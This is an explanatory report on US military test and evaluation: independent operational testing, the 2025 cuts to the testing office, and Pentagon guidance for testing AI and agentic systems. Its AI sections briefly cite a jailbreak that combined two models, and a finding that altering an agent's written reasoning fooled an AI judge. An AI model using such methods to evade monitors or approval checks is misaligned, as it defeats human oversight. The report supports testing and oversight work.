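In an invented example, an old jammer works on 90% of missions and protects 80% of attacks when it works. A new one works on only 60% of missions but protects 90% of attacks when it works. The new jammer is better when it works, but overall it protects 54% of attacks, compared with 72% for the old one. An official who saw only the 54% would not know whether to ask for a stronger signal or more durable parts.

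The verdicts are not completely independent, since DOT&E named poor reliability as one reason some systems in 2025 were less than fully effective. A system can also perform one function well and still not be effective. FlightGlobal, covering the same annual report, described a new infrared sensor for the Navy's F/A-18 fighter that could detect realistic targets at useful distances but had problems that limited its effectiveness in air combat.

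The jammer's favorable result is also narrow in scope, because the office's comparison with the AN/ALQ-99 covers only the threats that testers could put on the range. Outdoor test ranges could not reproduce the crowded radio environment of a war against an advanced enemy, or that enemy's newest equipment, so the office supplemented the flights with modeling data from the program.

### Limits of program statistics

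The operational test office had 173 systems on its oversight list at the end of September 2025, after a review of which ones it could remove. It chooses programs because they are expensive, interest Congress or senior officials, or provide an important combat capability, so their failure rate may not apply to cheaper and simpler equipment. The counts also omit any program that officials canceled after bad developmental results, although such a cancellation would be a success for developmental testing. This omission probably matters little, since the National Research Council noted in 2006 that the Pentagon had rarely ended a critical program because of test results alone.

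The pass rate can also change because the requirements change. An ambitious requirement helps a program win approval, so program staff have reason to promise a lot, and the system may later miss a target that was never realistic. Officials can relax a requirement during development, and a system that would have failed may then pass. The 2015 panel wanted them to do this only with high-level approval and after studying the effect on missions and costs.

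Repairs make the two stages harder to compare. According to DOT&E, engineers worked on the Next Generation Jammer's reliability both before and during its operational test, so its developmental data come partly from an older design. If repairs improve a system's results while field conditions worsen them, both effects could be large even when the difference between the stages is small. The Stryker's δ is easier to interpret because the Army made no major changes to the vehicle between late developmental testing and the operational test.

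Outsiders can check only some of this. The full assessment of the jammer's effectiveness and the jammer's results against cyberattacks are classified, and some programs under oversight are entirely secret. DOT&E itself did not have enough data to reach a full verdict on effectiveness, suitability or survivability in ten of the 28 system evaluations it published in fiscal year 2025.

The largest gap is the lack of a systematic comparison between test results and performance in combat. The Defense Science Board found in 2008 that the Secretary of Defense's office kept few records of developmental test results and that the department had lost lessons from past programs. The National Research Council's 2015 panel recommended a shared database of reliability results from developmental tests, operational tests and use after deployment, along with the conditions in which each system had operated.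 Analysts could use it to check how often each kind of test had predicted performance in the field. Without that evidence, the main reasons to trust an operational verdict more than a developmental one are that operational tests more closely resemble combat and that individual cases support doing so.

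## What independent testers change, and what they cost

Operational tests resemble combat more closely than developmental tests do, and different people judge the results. A program manager who has promised to deliver a weapon on schedule and within budget has reasons to prefer a short test and a favorable report, so Congress gave part of the judgment to people whose careers do not depend on the program. How much this improves the evidence depends on which decisions these independent testers control, and in the Pentagon they control only some.

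### The parts of independence

Someone has to plan a test, run it, score the results, pay for it, publish the findings and decide whether production goes ahead. An organization can be independent in some of these roles but not others. The table shows how the Pentagon divides the roles for a major weapon on the standard acquisition route.

| Role | Who mainly holds it | What the Pentagon's operational test office can do |
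|---|---|---|
| Planning | The service's operational test agency | Approve or reject the plan for the initial operational test |
| Running | The service's operational test agency | Observe |
| Scoring | The agency, for its own report | Analyze the same data and reach a separate verdict |
| Paying | Largely the program under test | Refuse to approve a plan without enough funding |
| Publishing | The office | Send Congress the same report that the Secretary receives, and issue an unclassified annual report |
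| Stopping production | Senior acquisition officials, and Congress through its control of funding | Make full production wait for the test and the report, but not veto it |

Separate scoring matters because evaluators can draw different conclusions from the same trials, as they did with the Sergeant York.

Testers are least independent when it comes to money and data. Even if they are free to reach any verdict, they may lack the information to support it. Air Force and Navy officials told GAO for its December 2025 review that testers rely on programs for funding and have no money of their own to invest in digital tools. Army testers must get data through the program manager. Air Force testers depend on acquisition officials to obtain a contractor's data and models, which has sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation.

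### What the office changed

The office took time to become effective after Congress created it. In its early years it observed only a limited number of operational tests, according to GAO's *Testing Oversight* (1987). GAO's *Quality of DOD Operational Testing and Reporting* (1988) concluded that tests under the office's oversight tended to make weapons look better than they would probably be in combat. GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988), which summarizes the same review of six weapons, adds that the office had some effect on testing but very little on major production decisions.

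GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997) was more favorable. GAO studied 13 weapon systems and recorded how the office had affected the testing of each.

| Effect of the office | Systems, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| More realistic test conditions | 9 |
| More testing than the service had proposed | 8 |
| Better collection or analysis of data | 7 |
| Further operational testing after the initial test | 6 |
| A conclusion that differed from the service's | 5 |

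The Javelin, a portable antitank missile, is a good example of what the office can achieve through its power over planning. The Army had made more than 50 design changes since the missile's initial operational test in 1993 and considered technical tests enough to show it was still suitable for combat. The office insisted on another operational test before full-rate production and required soldiers to carry the missiles a realistic distance before firing them. Some missiles then failed to leave the launch tube because of a badly designed restraining pin and wiring harness, and the Army redesigned the assembly.

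Independent scoring can reveal a system's strengths as well as its faults. For the Longbow Apache, a new version of an attack helicopter, the office required the Army to test a company of the older helicopters alongside it. The new version was about eight times as survivable and had no friendly-fire incidents, compared with 34 for the older one. The office's own analysis also showed that crews had used one firing technique in over half of their engagements. The technique let them take cover immediately after detecting a target and protected them unexpectedly well, but the Army's test report did not mention it.

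Another dispute was about how to describe missing evidence. Joint STARS is an aircraft whose radar monitors vehicles on the ground. When hills blocked its view, the Air Force wanted to record "nothing significant to report." The office objected that the crew had been unable to see anything.

The office had less influence over what happened after a test. It reported that the M1A2 tank was unsuitable, partly because the turret sometimes moved without a command, and that Joint STARS had demonstrated only 18 of 71 performance criteria. The Pentagon approved full-rate production of both. It also approved the C-17 transport plane, although turbulence behind the planes made it dangerous to drop paratroopers from a close formation. The Army wanted to complete a large airdrop in about 30 minutes, but safe spacing between the planes stretched it to two and a half hours.

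An unfavorable report could still lead to repairs. The Army thought the M1A2 needed no further operational testing, but the Secretary of Defense required it. The turret problem came back in the 1995 test, which the testers suspended until the Army made more changes. When they resumed in 1996, they found that the changes had worked. The tank was not judged suitable until then, several years after its first test.

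GAO concluded that independence, including the authority to report directly to Congress, was the foundation of the office's effectiveness. The services' own testers largely agreed. Some told GAO they found it easier to take positions unpopular with program managers when the office separately supported them.

This is fairly strong evidence that the office made tests more demanding, but weaker evidence that weapons performed better in combat as a result. GAO chose the 13 systems by judgment to cover a range of programs, and it counted changes to tests, not failures those changes prevented. It also could not measure how often a service planned a better test because it expected the office to object to a weak one. Many program and service officials thought the extra testing was not worth the time and money.

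### The 2025 reorganization

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop all work that the law did not require and to cut its staff. The Department of Defense memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) gave two reasons: an internal review had identified redundant functions that affected how quickly the military could deploy weapons, and the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

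The order limited the office to 30 civilian and 15 military posts. It placed the office's senior executives on leave, ended contractor support within a week, and put Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, in charge. The office kept its legal authority to approve plans and report to Congress, but its staff did not have the director's legal protection against unexplained removal.

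Even at $250,000 a year each, salaries for the 96 civilian posts that were cut would account for only $24 million of the claimed $300 million in savings, so most of the savings would have to come from contracts and other activities. In August 2026 members of Congress were still asking who had produced the estimate and what analysis it was based on.

There is also little evidence of redundancy. Nine months before the order, the Pentagon's advisers had considered merging the oversight of developmental and operational testing. The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) found that no reorganization it examined was likely to make testing faster or more efficient and recommended keeping the existing structure. However, the board did not say how many people the office needed.

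Press accounts give different figures for the cuts, partly because they count different things. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported that the office had 126 authorized civilian posts, 106 of them filled. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported a staff of 94, including 82 civilians, possibly from a different date. GAO's figures show 30 authorized civilian posts in June 2025 and a partial recovery to 45 by January 2026.

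They also settle how many programs left the oversight list. The list had 237 programs in fiscal year 2021, 243 in 2022, 266 in 2023, 265 in 2024 and 173 in 2025, so it lost 92 programs, or 35%, in the last year. The 173 figure is the number after the removals, though Breaking Defense took it to be the number before them. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), an advocacy group, gives a drop from 251 to 152, probably because it compared lists issued on other dates.

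Military Times (2026) reports that some of the 92 programs had finished testing, some had merged with other programs, and the Pentagon had canceled others. For the rest, the office decided that its oversight was no longer necessary. The published figures do not show how many programs fell into each group, so we cannot tell how much of the decline was due to the loss of staff.

GAO's June 2026 audit found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Action officers, the staff who follow individual weapons, said they had more programs, programs in unfamiliar fields, or both. They also had trouble getting test data for about two months, because the stopped contract was with the organization that stored it. They believed troops were now more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls."

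The officers know the work in detail, but they also have an interest in the size of their office. The audit did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office would otherwise have caught. That is not very reassuring, because only about a year had passed and a smaller staff would be less likely to document any shortfalls.

A small office can be effective. In 1997, when GAO judged the office's work favorably, it had 41 authorized posts for operational testing and oversaw 219 programs, or 5.3 per post. The ratio was 2.1 before the 2025 cuts, 5.8 just after them, and 3.8 once the office had 45 posts. These ratios are rough because they include administrative posts and leave out contractors. The office has also gained duties since the 1990s, such as assessing cyber vulnerabilities. Still, the ratios suggest that the sudden loss of expertise and data may have done more damage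 than the final number of posts.

The office was still willing to publish bad results. Its March 2026 annual report, which included the low pass rates described earlier, came out after most of the cuts. The reorganization therefore appears to have limited how much the office could examine more than how freely it could criticize.

### Weapons on the faster route

Losing staff matters more when the services can choose which tests apply. Weapons on the middle tier of acquisition, the Pentagon's route for building or fielding a prototype within five years, face fewer of the standard requirements. Only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts were on the oversight list in February 2026, Military Times reported, although Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of them.

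Action officers told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. They were describing a possible problem, and a service can have good reasons to choose a faster route. But the office cannot judge tests it does not oversee, and GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee such programs.

Congressional action has had limited effect so far. In December 2025, Congress gave instructions to fund the office adequately, including contracts with research centers. A statement accompanying the 2026 spending law also required a report within 60 days on how the reorganization had affected testing, but the office had not submitted it by May 2026.

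### The dispute over public reports

On July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports from its website. POGO found that anyone who knew the files' addresses could still open them on August 17. The Pentagon said the removal was meant to strengthen operational security. That explanation is hard to reconcile with leaving the files online, and the reports were unclassified.

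POGO argues that the removal appears to break two laws. One requires the director to give Congress an unclassified annual report with no restrictions on its distribution. The other requires the Pentagon to post on a public website the reports it must by law submit to Congress. A file that no page links to is hardly public in any useful sense, though the office might answer that it remains posted.

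In an August 12 letter released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), members of the armed services committees asked Hegseth to restore the reports and reverse the staff cuts. They gave him until August 26 to answer 26 questions, including whether defense companies had helped decide which programs left the oversight list. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that lawmakers were still demanding answers on August 31.

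Congress can still receive the office's findings without public links, so the immediate loss is to everyone else. Outside analysts use the annual reports to count how many weapons pass and check whether a fault reported one year is still there the next. A program manager may also find it easier to leave a fault unfixed when few people know about it.

### The case against late tests

The office has drawn complaints for almost as long as it has existed. In 1993 a Pentagon advisory panel on acquisition law concluded that the office promoted unnecessary oversight, demanded too much detail and left the services too little discretion. The next year, the Pentagon proposed reducing the office's authority. GAO opposed the change, saying it addressed perceived rather than documented problems, and Congress did not adopt it.

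In June 2025 GAO found that 79 major programs expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver a first capability, up from 10 years in 2019. GAO attributes much of the delay to unrealistic plans that assumed a weapon would do well in its tests. Program officials often blame problems discovered in testing, but the tests did not cause those problems. POGO's *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon Testing Benefits* (2015) likewise presents an earlier GAO review as a rebuttal of industry's complaints about cost and delay, though POGO has long campaigned for the office.

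The critics have a stronger point about timing. Contractors, developmental testers and operational testers often work one after another, and the Defense Science Board found that information was lost or delayed at each handoff. The enemy's weapons may also change between the time officials write the requirements and the operational test. Air Force officials told GAO that testers had traditionally not shared their findings until the final report was signed, so engineers lost time they could have spent fixing problems.

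In an invented example, a new vehicle has a 25% chance of a serious fault. A full operational test would cost $20 million, including the delay, and would find the fault 80% of the time. Repairs would cost $30 million at that stage or $150 million once units had the vehicle, so finding the fault early would save $120 million. The test has a 20% chance (80% of 25%) of producing that saving, so it saves $24 million on average, slightly more than it costs. If the chance of a fault were 15%, the average saving would be $14.4 million, less than the test costs. A service and an office that agreed on every cost could therefore still disagree about whether to run the test if the service thought a fault was less likely.

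Now suppose soldiers could try a prototype two years earlier. This trial would cost $8 million and would find a fault, if there was one, only half the time, but repairs would then cost just $5 million. The trial would save about $18 million on average, more than twice its cost. If it found nothing, the chance of a fault would fall to 14%, and the later test would save about $14 million on average but cost $20 million. A manager who counted only repair bills would then skip the later test, leaving a 14% chance that soldiers would get a faulty vehicle. Deaths and lost battles do not appear in a program's budget, which is a good reason for someone outside the program to decide whether the later test is necessary.

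### Earlier testing and its risks

The Defense Science Board recommended that testing start before a formal program begins and continue after units receive the weapon. Testers would automate more of their work, reuse each other's data, and update their assumptions about the enemy throughout development. The Pentagon would also collect data from training and operations in a shared repository.

This would suit software especially well. Kessel Run, an Air Force program that writes software for air operations centers, was releasing an update to one of its applications every 3.3 hours on average, too often to hold a separate operational test for each. Kessel Run's developers worked with testers inside their teams but complained that operational tests often measured the software against old requirements that users no longer cared about.

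Earlier testing means testing components and subsystems before the complete weapon. The board found that recent programs for hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, had hurried past structured versions of these tests to full-scale tests of the assembled weapon. Most of the full-scale tests failed. When many new parts fly together for the first time, a failure can be expensive and hard to explain.

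In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations along similar lines. It said testers should help write a program's acquisition strategy, which sets out how the military will develop and buy the weapon. Officials in nearly half of the programs GAO examined said they had not asked testers for advice on the strategy. GAO also said testers should test in repeated cycles using digital twins, which are virtual models that engineers keep matched to the real system, and that programs should have written agreements about how users will give feedback throughout testing.

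The Pentagon agreed with seven of the recommendations and partly agreed with five. The Navy rejected the recommendation that it require user agreements, saying its policy already called for collaboration with operators. According to the August 2026 letter from members of Congress, the Pentagon had not yet addressed any of the 13.

Continuous testing also takes more of the testers' time, because they have to follow a weapon for years instead of arriving for one event. Even in 1997, staff of the operational test office told GAO that they could not attend every meeting of the joint teams that programs had set up to settle problems early. The office now has fewer people per program than before the 2025 cuts, which makes continuous testing harder to carry out.

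Joint teams can also put pressure on a tester's judgment. One staff member described being the only person to disagree in a meeting of 30 people trying to reach consensus. The Pentagon's inspector general had recommended that the office's representatives not vote on such teams. A tester who has helped choose a design may find it harder to report that the design was a mistake.

The Defense Science Board wanted testers to share data and start earlier, but it also wanted to keep operational oversight separate. It reasoned that developmental testers need to work closely with designers, while operational testers are more like graders. Both aims can be met if the people who score the final evidence did not help design the weapon and can still demand the test conditions they need.

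The alternative test route that Congress created in December 2025 meets only part of this standard, because the director can evaluate all the data but cannot insist on a particular test plan. An evaluator with only those powers could have noticed the firing technique that the Army left out of its report on the Longbow Apache, because the data already existed. The Javelin's faulty pin would have been much harder to find, because the fault appeared only after the office required soldiers to carry the missiles before firing them.

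## How defense testers handle AI

On December 9, 2024, the Pentagon issued *DoD Manual 5000.101* along with its general rules for operational testing. The manual covers testing of systems that contain AI, meaning systems whose behavior comes from patterns in data instead of rules that a programmer wrote. It treats an AI model as one component of a weapon or other military system, and requires tests of the model both alone and after it is installed.

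The manual is much stricter about testing the installed model than about testing the model alone. Tests of the model alone "may include" measurements such as its accuracy or resistance to attack. Once the model is installed, testers must examine how it interacts with other components and with human operators, how it behaves in realistic test cases, the consequences of its errors, and whether unexpected behavior emerges as the system learns. They must also consider whether engineers changed the model to fit it into the system. For example, engineers might compress a drone-recognition model to run on a vehicle's small computer, and the compressed version may make mistakes that the original did not.

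Testers also have to find out whether users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves the conditions in which it performs well, and whether they can react to unexpected behavior in time. A drone detector with a low error rate can still be dangerous if its crew cannot notice the errors, and tests of the model alone would not reveal that danger.

### Four kinds of dataset

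A model learns from examples, so the meaning of a good score depends heavily on how testers choose and protect their own examples. The manual distinguishes four kinds of dataset.

| Dataset | Who uses it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers | Teach the model. Nobody may use it to evaluate operational performance. |
| Validation | Developers | Check how well the model is learning and adjust its settings |
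| Test | Developers and testers | Measure the finished model's capabilities and limits in a consistent way |
| Independent test | Testers only | Judge the model on realistic examples it has not met, including erroneous ones |

Developers never see the independent test set, because even an honest developer can get a misleading score from examples available during development. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of a model that tells drones from birds, and every version is right 80% of the time. On a set of 100 pictures, some versions will do better than others by luck. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the best will get about 87 right on average. The developer picks that version and reports its score, but on new pictures it will still be right only 80% of the time. Developers who have the pictures may also train on them, by accident or on purpose.

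The manual requires the independent set to represent operational conditions, draw on existing military planning scenarios and include examples unlike the training data. Testers should also enlarge it over time. Keeping the set secret does not make it realistic. If all the pictures, including the secret ones, came from a desert in clear weather, a high score would be little evidence of good performance over a foggy coast.

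This procedure suits a model that labels pictures, because each picture has a right answer and its answer to one does not affect the next. An AI agent's actions change what it sees next, so a fixed set of withheld inputs would cover only a small part of what it does.

### What the manual leaves out

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples labeled with the right answers. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code. The department planned to update the manual when test procedures for these technologies matured. Most current AI agents are built around generative models, so the manual leaves out the systems for which testers probably most need guidance.

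It is unclear whether the exclusion still stands, since officials planned to rewrite test policies in 2026 and could narrow or remove it. The exclusion probably never exempted generative AI from all operational testing, because the general rules still apply, but it left testers without a procedure designed for such systems.

The US military already uses generative AI. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command, which directs US forces in the Middle East, used Anthropic's model Claude in Operation Epic Fury through the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir. The Department of War, as the Trump administration now calls the Department of Defense, also offers its personnel generative models such as Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok through a service called GenAI.mil.

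### Advice for developmental testers

Two months after the manual, the office responsible for developmental testing published the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) for its own testers. The guidebook covers datasets, models and the systems that contain them. It calls for evidence about performance at the component, subsystem, complete system and mission levels. Unlike the manual, it includes reinforcement learning and briefly introduces generative AI, but it leaves fuller treatment of both to later releases.

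The guidebook's most useful advice is to measure average and worst-case performance separately. Interpolating between test results, as testers of ordinary weapons often do, can miss the worst cases. With many AI models, a very small change in the input can produce a completely different output, and bad results can occur anywhere, not just at the edges of the expected conditions. Aircraft designers know from physics to expect trouble near the speed of sound, but testers usually have no theory for predicting where an AI model will perform badly.

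A model that fails on one input in 1,000 has a 90% chance of getting through 100 randomly chosen inputs without a failure. But if an enemy finds one of the bad inputs, the model may fail every time. The guidebook therefore recommends adversarial searches, in which testers look for failures by using each result to choose the next test. These searches are good at finding faults but do not measure the average failure rate, so testers also need ordinary sampling.

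Generative models are also harder to test because people often use them for tasks that their developers did not specifically train them to do. The guidebook's example is ChatGPT's ability to write computer programs, which somewhat surprised its developers. A radar's designers usually know all its major functions, but testers of a generative model may have to find out which other tasks it can do reliably, as well as how well it does the one they were asked about.

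The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which leads the department's work on AI, had published its own framework in April 2024 on what to include in a plan for testing AI within a larger system. The framework is supplementary guidance for program offices, while the manual sets procedures that operational testers must follow.

*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) shows more clearly how much the framework adds. It examines the guidance for the software acquisition pathway, the Pentagon's route for buying systems that consist mainly of software. Lugo and Davis invented two programs and followed each through its planning documents. One was for an AI system that combined images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. The other was for conventional software that planned fuel-efficient flights.

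Lugo and Davis rated the guidance as explicit, partial or absent on five subjects. For the targeting system, they rated it explicit on testing but only partial on data, cybersecurity, maintenance over the system's life, and human oversight. The explicit rating depended on the AI office's supplementary guidance, which explains how to set standards for a system whose outputs vary and how to describe the conditions in which it works. The core instructions require a test strategy but are less specific about these matters, so a program office that overlooked the supplement might test the targeting system as if it were ordinary software. For the flight planner, the core instructions were generally enough.

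One of the two authors made all the ratings, and their list of documents does not include DoD Manual 5000.101. A rating of "explicit" means only that a program office can find directions for planning its tests, not that anyone has tried those tests and found that they predict performance in use.

### Eight assumptions behind established tests

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (August 2026), Richard, Frase and colleagues examined whether tests of this kind could justify confidence in AI agents that help commanders plan operations and direct forces. They screened 26 public documents, mainly from the US, the UK and NATO, and extracted 240 test practices. They counted a practice only if they could identify what testers examined, at what stage and against what criterion. They then worked out what each method assumes about the system under test and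 compared those assumptions with the properties of AI agents. The table lists the eight assumptions they found.

| What testers assume | Why an AI agent may not fit |
|---|---|
| Behavior falls into classes, so one example can stand for many | The agent makes up its own sequence of actions, and similar requests can lead to very different sequences |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | The agent decides what to look up while it works |
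| The set of connected tools and systems is fixed | Tools, databases and other agents may join after testing |
| Repeated trials are independent and come from a stable process | Small early differences change later steps, and memory can carry over from one trial to the next |
| Results remain valid until someone declares a change to the system | Stored memories can change the agent's behavior while its software version stays the same |
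| The objective stays the same | The agent reorders its priorities as the situation changes |
| A component's tested behavior is a good guide to its behavior once embedded | Agents exchange messages whose content nobody specified in advance |
| A human operator can understand the system and intervene in time | Agents may act too fast, or in too many places at once, for the operator to follow |

Some of these assumptions have failed for ordinary weapons too. The Patriot's clock error, for example, grew even though nobody had changed the software. But that error followed a simple formula, and a restart would have removed it. The effect of an agent's memories follows no such formula, and erasing them could defeat the purpose of some agents, such as one that keeps track of ships from one watch to the next.

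Memory also affects how many trials testers need. The earlier formula assumes independent trials, so if an agent remembers previous ones, a run of successes may be much weaker evidence. Testers can clear the agent's memory before each trial, but then they are testing an agent with no memories, while users may have one with months of them.

Lugo and Davis found explicit guidance on testing, while Richard and colleagues found serious gaps, because they asked different questions. Lugo and Davis looked for instructions that a program office could follow, and their targeting system was not an agent that chose its own tools and tasks. Richard and colleagues asked whether test results from following such instructions would support a conclusion about an agent in use. A program can therefore complete every planned test and still have little basis for predicting what its agent will do.

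### Why tests of one agent may not predict several

The assumption about embedded components is the most relevant to assembled systems. Richard and colleagues divide it into two conditions. First, a component's behavior in tests must remain a reliable guide to its behavior once embedded, so that testers can limit and explain any differences. Second, testers must be able to predict how the whole will behave from its components and their specified interactions. If both hold, testers at each level of assembly can concentrate on what is new there and rely on earlier results for the rest.

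Engineers normally settle the interface between two components during design, so testers know what should pass across it. Two AI agents may instead communicate through messages in ordinary language, which one writes during the mission and the other interprets. Hamlet and colleagues' method depends on sorting a component's inputs into classes. Messages between agents are hard to sort this way, which makes it hard to weight the results of component tests to match actual use.

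According to Richard and colleagues, an assembly can defeat the inference from its parts in four ways:

- The assembly behaves in a way that testers cannot trace to any one component.
- Agents produce answers that are each valid but contradict one another when combined.
- An error passes from agent to agent and gains authority each time one of them repeats it.
- The arrangement of the agents affects the result as much as the quality of each agent does.

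One of their scenarios illustrates the problem of contradictory answers. A planning system receives a campaign objective and divides the work among three agents, one each for supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. A coordinating agent combines their plans. Each plan is sound by itself, but the three may rest on different assumptions about where friendly forces will be and when. The supply plan might keep a brigade near a port until Thursday, while the strike plan needs it 200 kilometers inland on Tuesday.

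Testing the supply agent alone could not reveal this fault, because its plan contains no mistake. Human staffs also produce conflicting plans, but officers have a chance to notice the conflicts when they coordinate with one another. In the scenario, the coordinating agent has taken over those exchanges, so the officers no longer get that chance.

Testing the complete planning system would probably reveal the conflict if someone compared the assumptions behind the three plans. The scenario is therefore a good argument against relying on component tests, but a weaker one against testing the whole system.

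Richard and colleagues give two other reasons why whole-system tests may not be enough. The number of combinations to test rises steeply with each added agent. Results also vary from run to run, and Richard and colleagues cite a study in which seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents had reported effects smaller than this variation. More runs can reveal a small effect, but the number needed grows quickly as the effect shrinks. To distinguish a success rate of 75% from one of 70%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, testers would need about 1,250 runs of each design. They could do that many in a simulation, but hardly in field exercises with real staff officers.

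Some experimental evidence suggests that a system can be less safe than its components. Richard and colleagues cite a civilian experiment in which an attacker got unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which had complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. As they acknowledge, the attacker chose that combination, so the result does not show how often a system built for military planning would fail.

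### Narrower claims

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record cannot support broad claims about how a system of agents will behave. They think testers could support narrower claims if the necessary methods mature.

Testers might claim that an agent is reliable in one role under stated conditions, such as that it reliably suggests supply routes in a particular region. Developers of self-driving cars already define the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may operate, and test it within those limits. This approach is harder in war because an enemy will try to create conditions outside those limits.

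A claim could also cover the agent's whole sequence of actions, not only its final answer. An agent may produce a good plan after consulting an outdated database or taking a forbidden step, and a tester who read only the plan would miss this. Reading every sequence takes a lot of work, so developers sometimes have another AI model judge them. These judges need testing too. In one experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised a judge's false-positive rate by as much as 90%.

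For some critical actions, software can enforce a rule while the agent is in use. For example, a checker could block any order to move a unit until an officer has approved it. Testers can then examine whether the checker works without predicting every plan the agent might make. This is probably the most practical of the proposals, but it works only for rules that someone can state precisely. A rule requiring approval is much easier to program than one requiring the agent to follow the commander's intent.

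Testers can also measure how much an agent's results vary when it repeats a task with the same software, tools and starting memory. That gives them a baseline for recognizing a real change later. After the agent enters service, they could keep a frozen copy of the version they tested, give it a sample of the inputs the agent in use receives, and compare how the two behave. A growing difference would suggest that the original test results no longer apply.

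For systems of several agents, Richard and colleagues suggest inserting known errors into the messages between agents to see whether the agents correct the errors or pass them on. Testers could also run the same scenarios with the agents arranged in different ways, which would help separate the effect of the arrangement from that of each agent. Testers would reassess the whole system when a new agent was added, even if that agent had passed its own tests.

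All this means that the decision to field an agent has to be revisited. Test results would expire under set conditions, and a particular person or office would be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. The Army's reluctance to retest the redesigned Javelin missile suggests that programs will not always welcome such conditions.

The study has important limits. Its authors inferred the eight weaknesses from descriptions of agents and test methods, without testing any agents. Many of the remedies come from preliminary papers, and nobody has tried them in military command. The authors used only public documents, so they may have missed classified work and the informal skills of experienced testers. They also interviewed about a dozen experts, but chose them through personal relationships, so the experts may share some of their views. The study makes a good case that agents strain the usual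 methods, but it cannot show how often those methods would give the wrong answer.

Richard and colleagues also did not assess how testers could show that human supervision works, but they did describe the difficulty. In another scenario, a system continually proposes new tasks for military units, and an officer approves them. The officer may approve more proposals because the system is getting better, or because approval has become a habit. Testers cannot tell which from the approval rate alone, so Richard and colleagues recommend recording rejections and the reasons for them.

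### What is public about Agent Network

On June 25, 2026, the Department of War announced Agent Network, a project of the kind Richard and colleagues had in mind. It will use AI agents to search intelligence and operational systems continuously and present options to commanders. According to MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology, the agents will work under human supervision and support operational planning and predictive targeting. The department describes the project's scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution." The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

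The launch announcement promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding, as Richard and colleagues noted. The department does not appear to have published any test results. The promise does not specify which organization will judge the results, which version of the system it will test, or how bad a result would have to be to delay fielding.

The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes a project led by the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, in partnership with military commands including those for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The same office wrote the 2024 framework on testing AI. Its expertise should help it find faults early, but it also has an interest in the project's success, much as a program manager does. An operational test agency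 or the Pentagon's operational test office could therefore judge the project more independently.

Supervision may also be difficult to test. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reported continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents. If a system produced 60 options an hour, one officer would have a minute to check each. A realistic test would therefore have to run at the pace of an actual operation, with as many officers as would be on duty.

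Agent Network might also qualify for the alternative test route that Congress created in December 2025, under which the director of the operational test office cannot require a particular test. A conflict between two agents' plans might then never appear in the data unless the project's own staff chose to test the agents together.

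## Experiments that compare AI models alone with AI systems in use

Civilian researchers have measured both how AI models do alone and how people do with the same models, and the difference can be very large. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Oxford trial in which 1,298 people in Britain read invented medical cases and were asked what might be wrong and how urgently the patient needed care. Some participants, chosen at random, consulted one of three AI models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+). The others used any source they liked, such as a search engine.

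Given the cases directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People who used those models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was no better than people who didn't use them. The gap was smaller for urgency. The models alone chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time, and people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time.

Accuracy fell in two steps. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations, partly because people left out details that the models had been given when tested alone. Even when a model did mention one, people often left it out of their own answers. A model that asked for missing details might prevent some of the first drop, but the second would remain unless people could also tell which of its suggestions to take seriously.

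The researchers also had AI models play the patients, which costs much less than using real participants. These simulated conversations did not predict how well the real participants would do.

The models and the cases stayed the same, so the gap came mainly from having people use the models to work on the cases. The participants were not ill themselves. All three models date from 2024, and the size of the gap may be different now.

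A model alone and a system in use can also produce different results for reasons unrelated to users. Developers may have added tools or a scaffold (an effect of assembly), or evaluators may have judged the results by a different standard (an effect of scoring). As with weapon tests, an experiment that changes users, assembly and scoring together can show that results differ, but not which of these changes caused the difference.

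### Experienced programmers

In early 2025, the best AI models could on their own solve 40 to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects with automated tests to check each solution. Most experts expected such models to save programmers time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested that expectation with 16 experienced programmers working on projects they already knew well.

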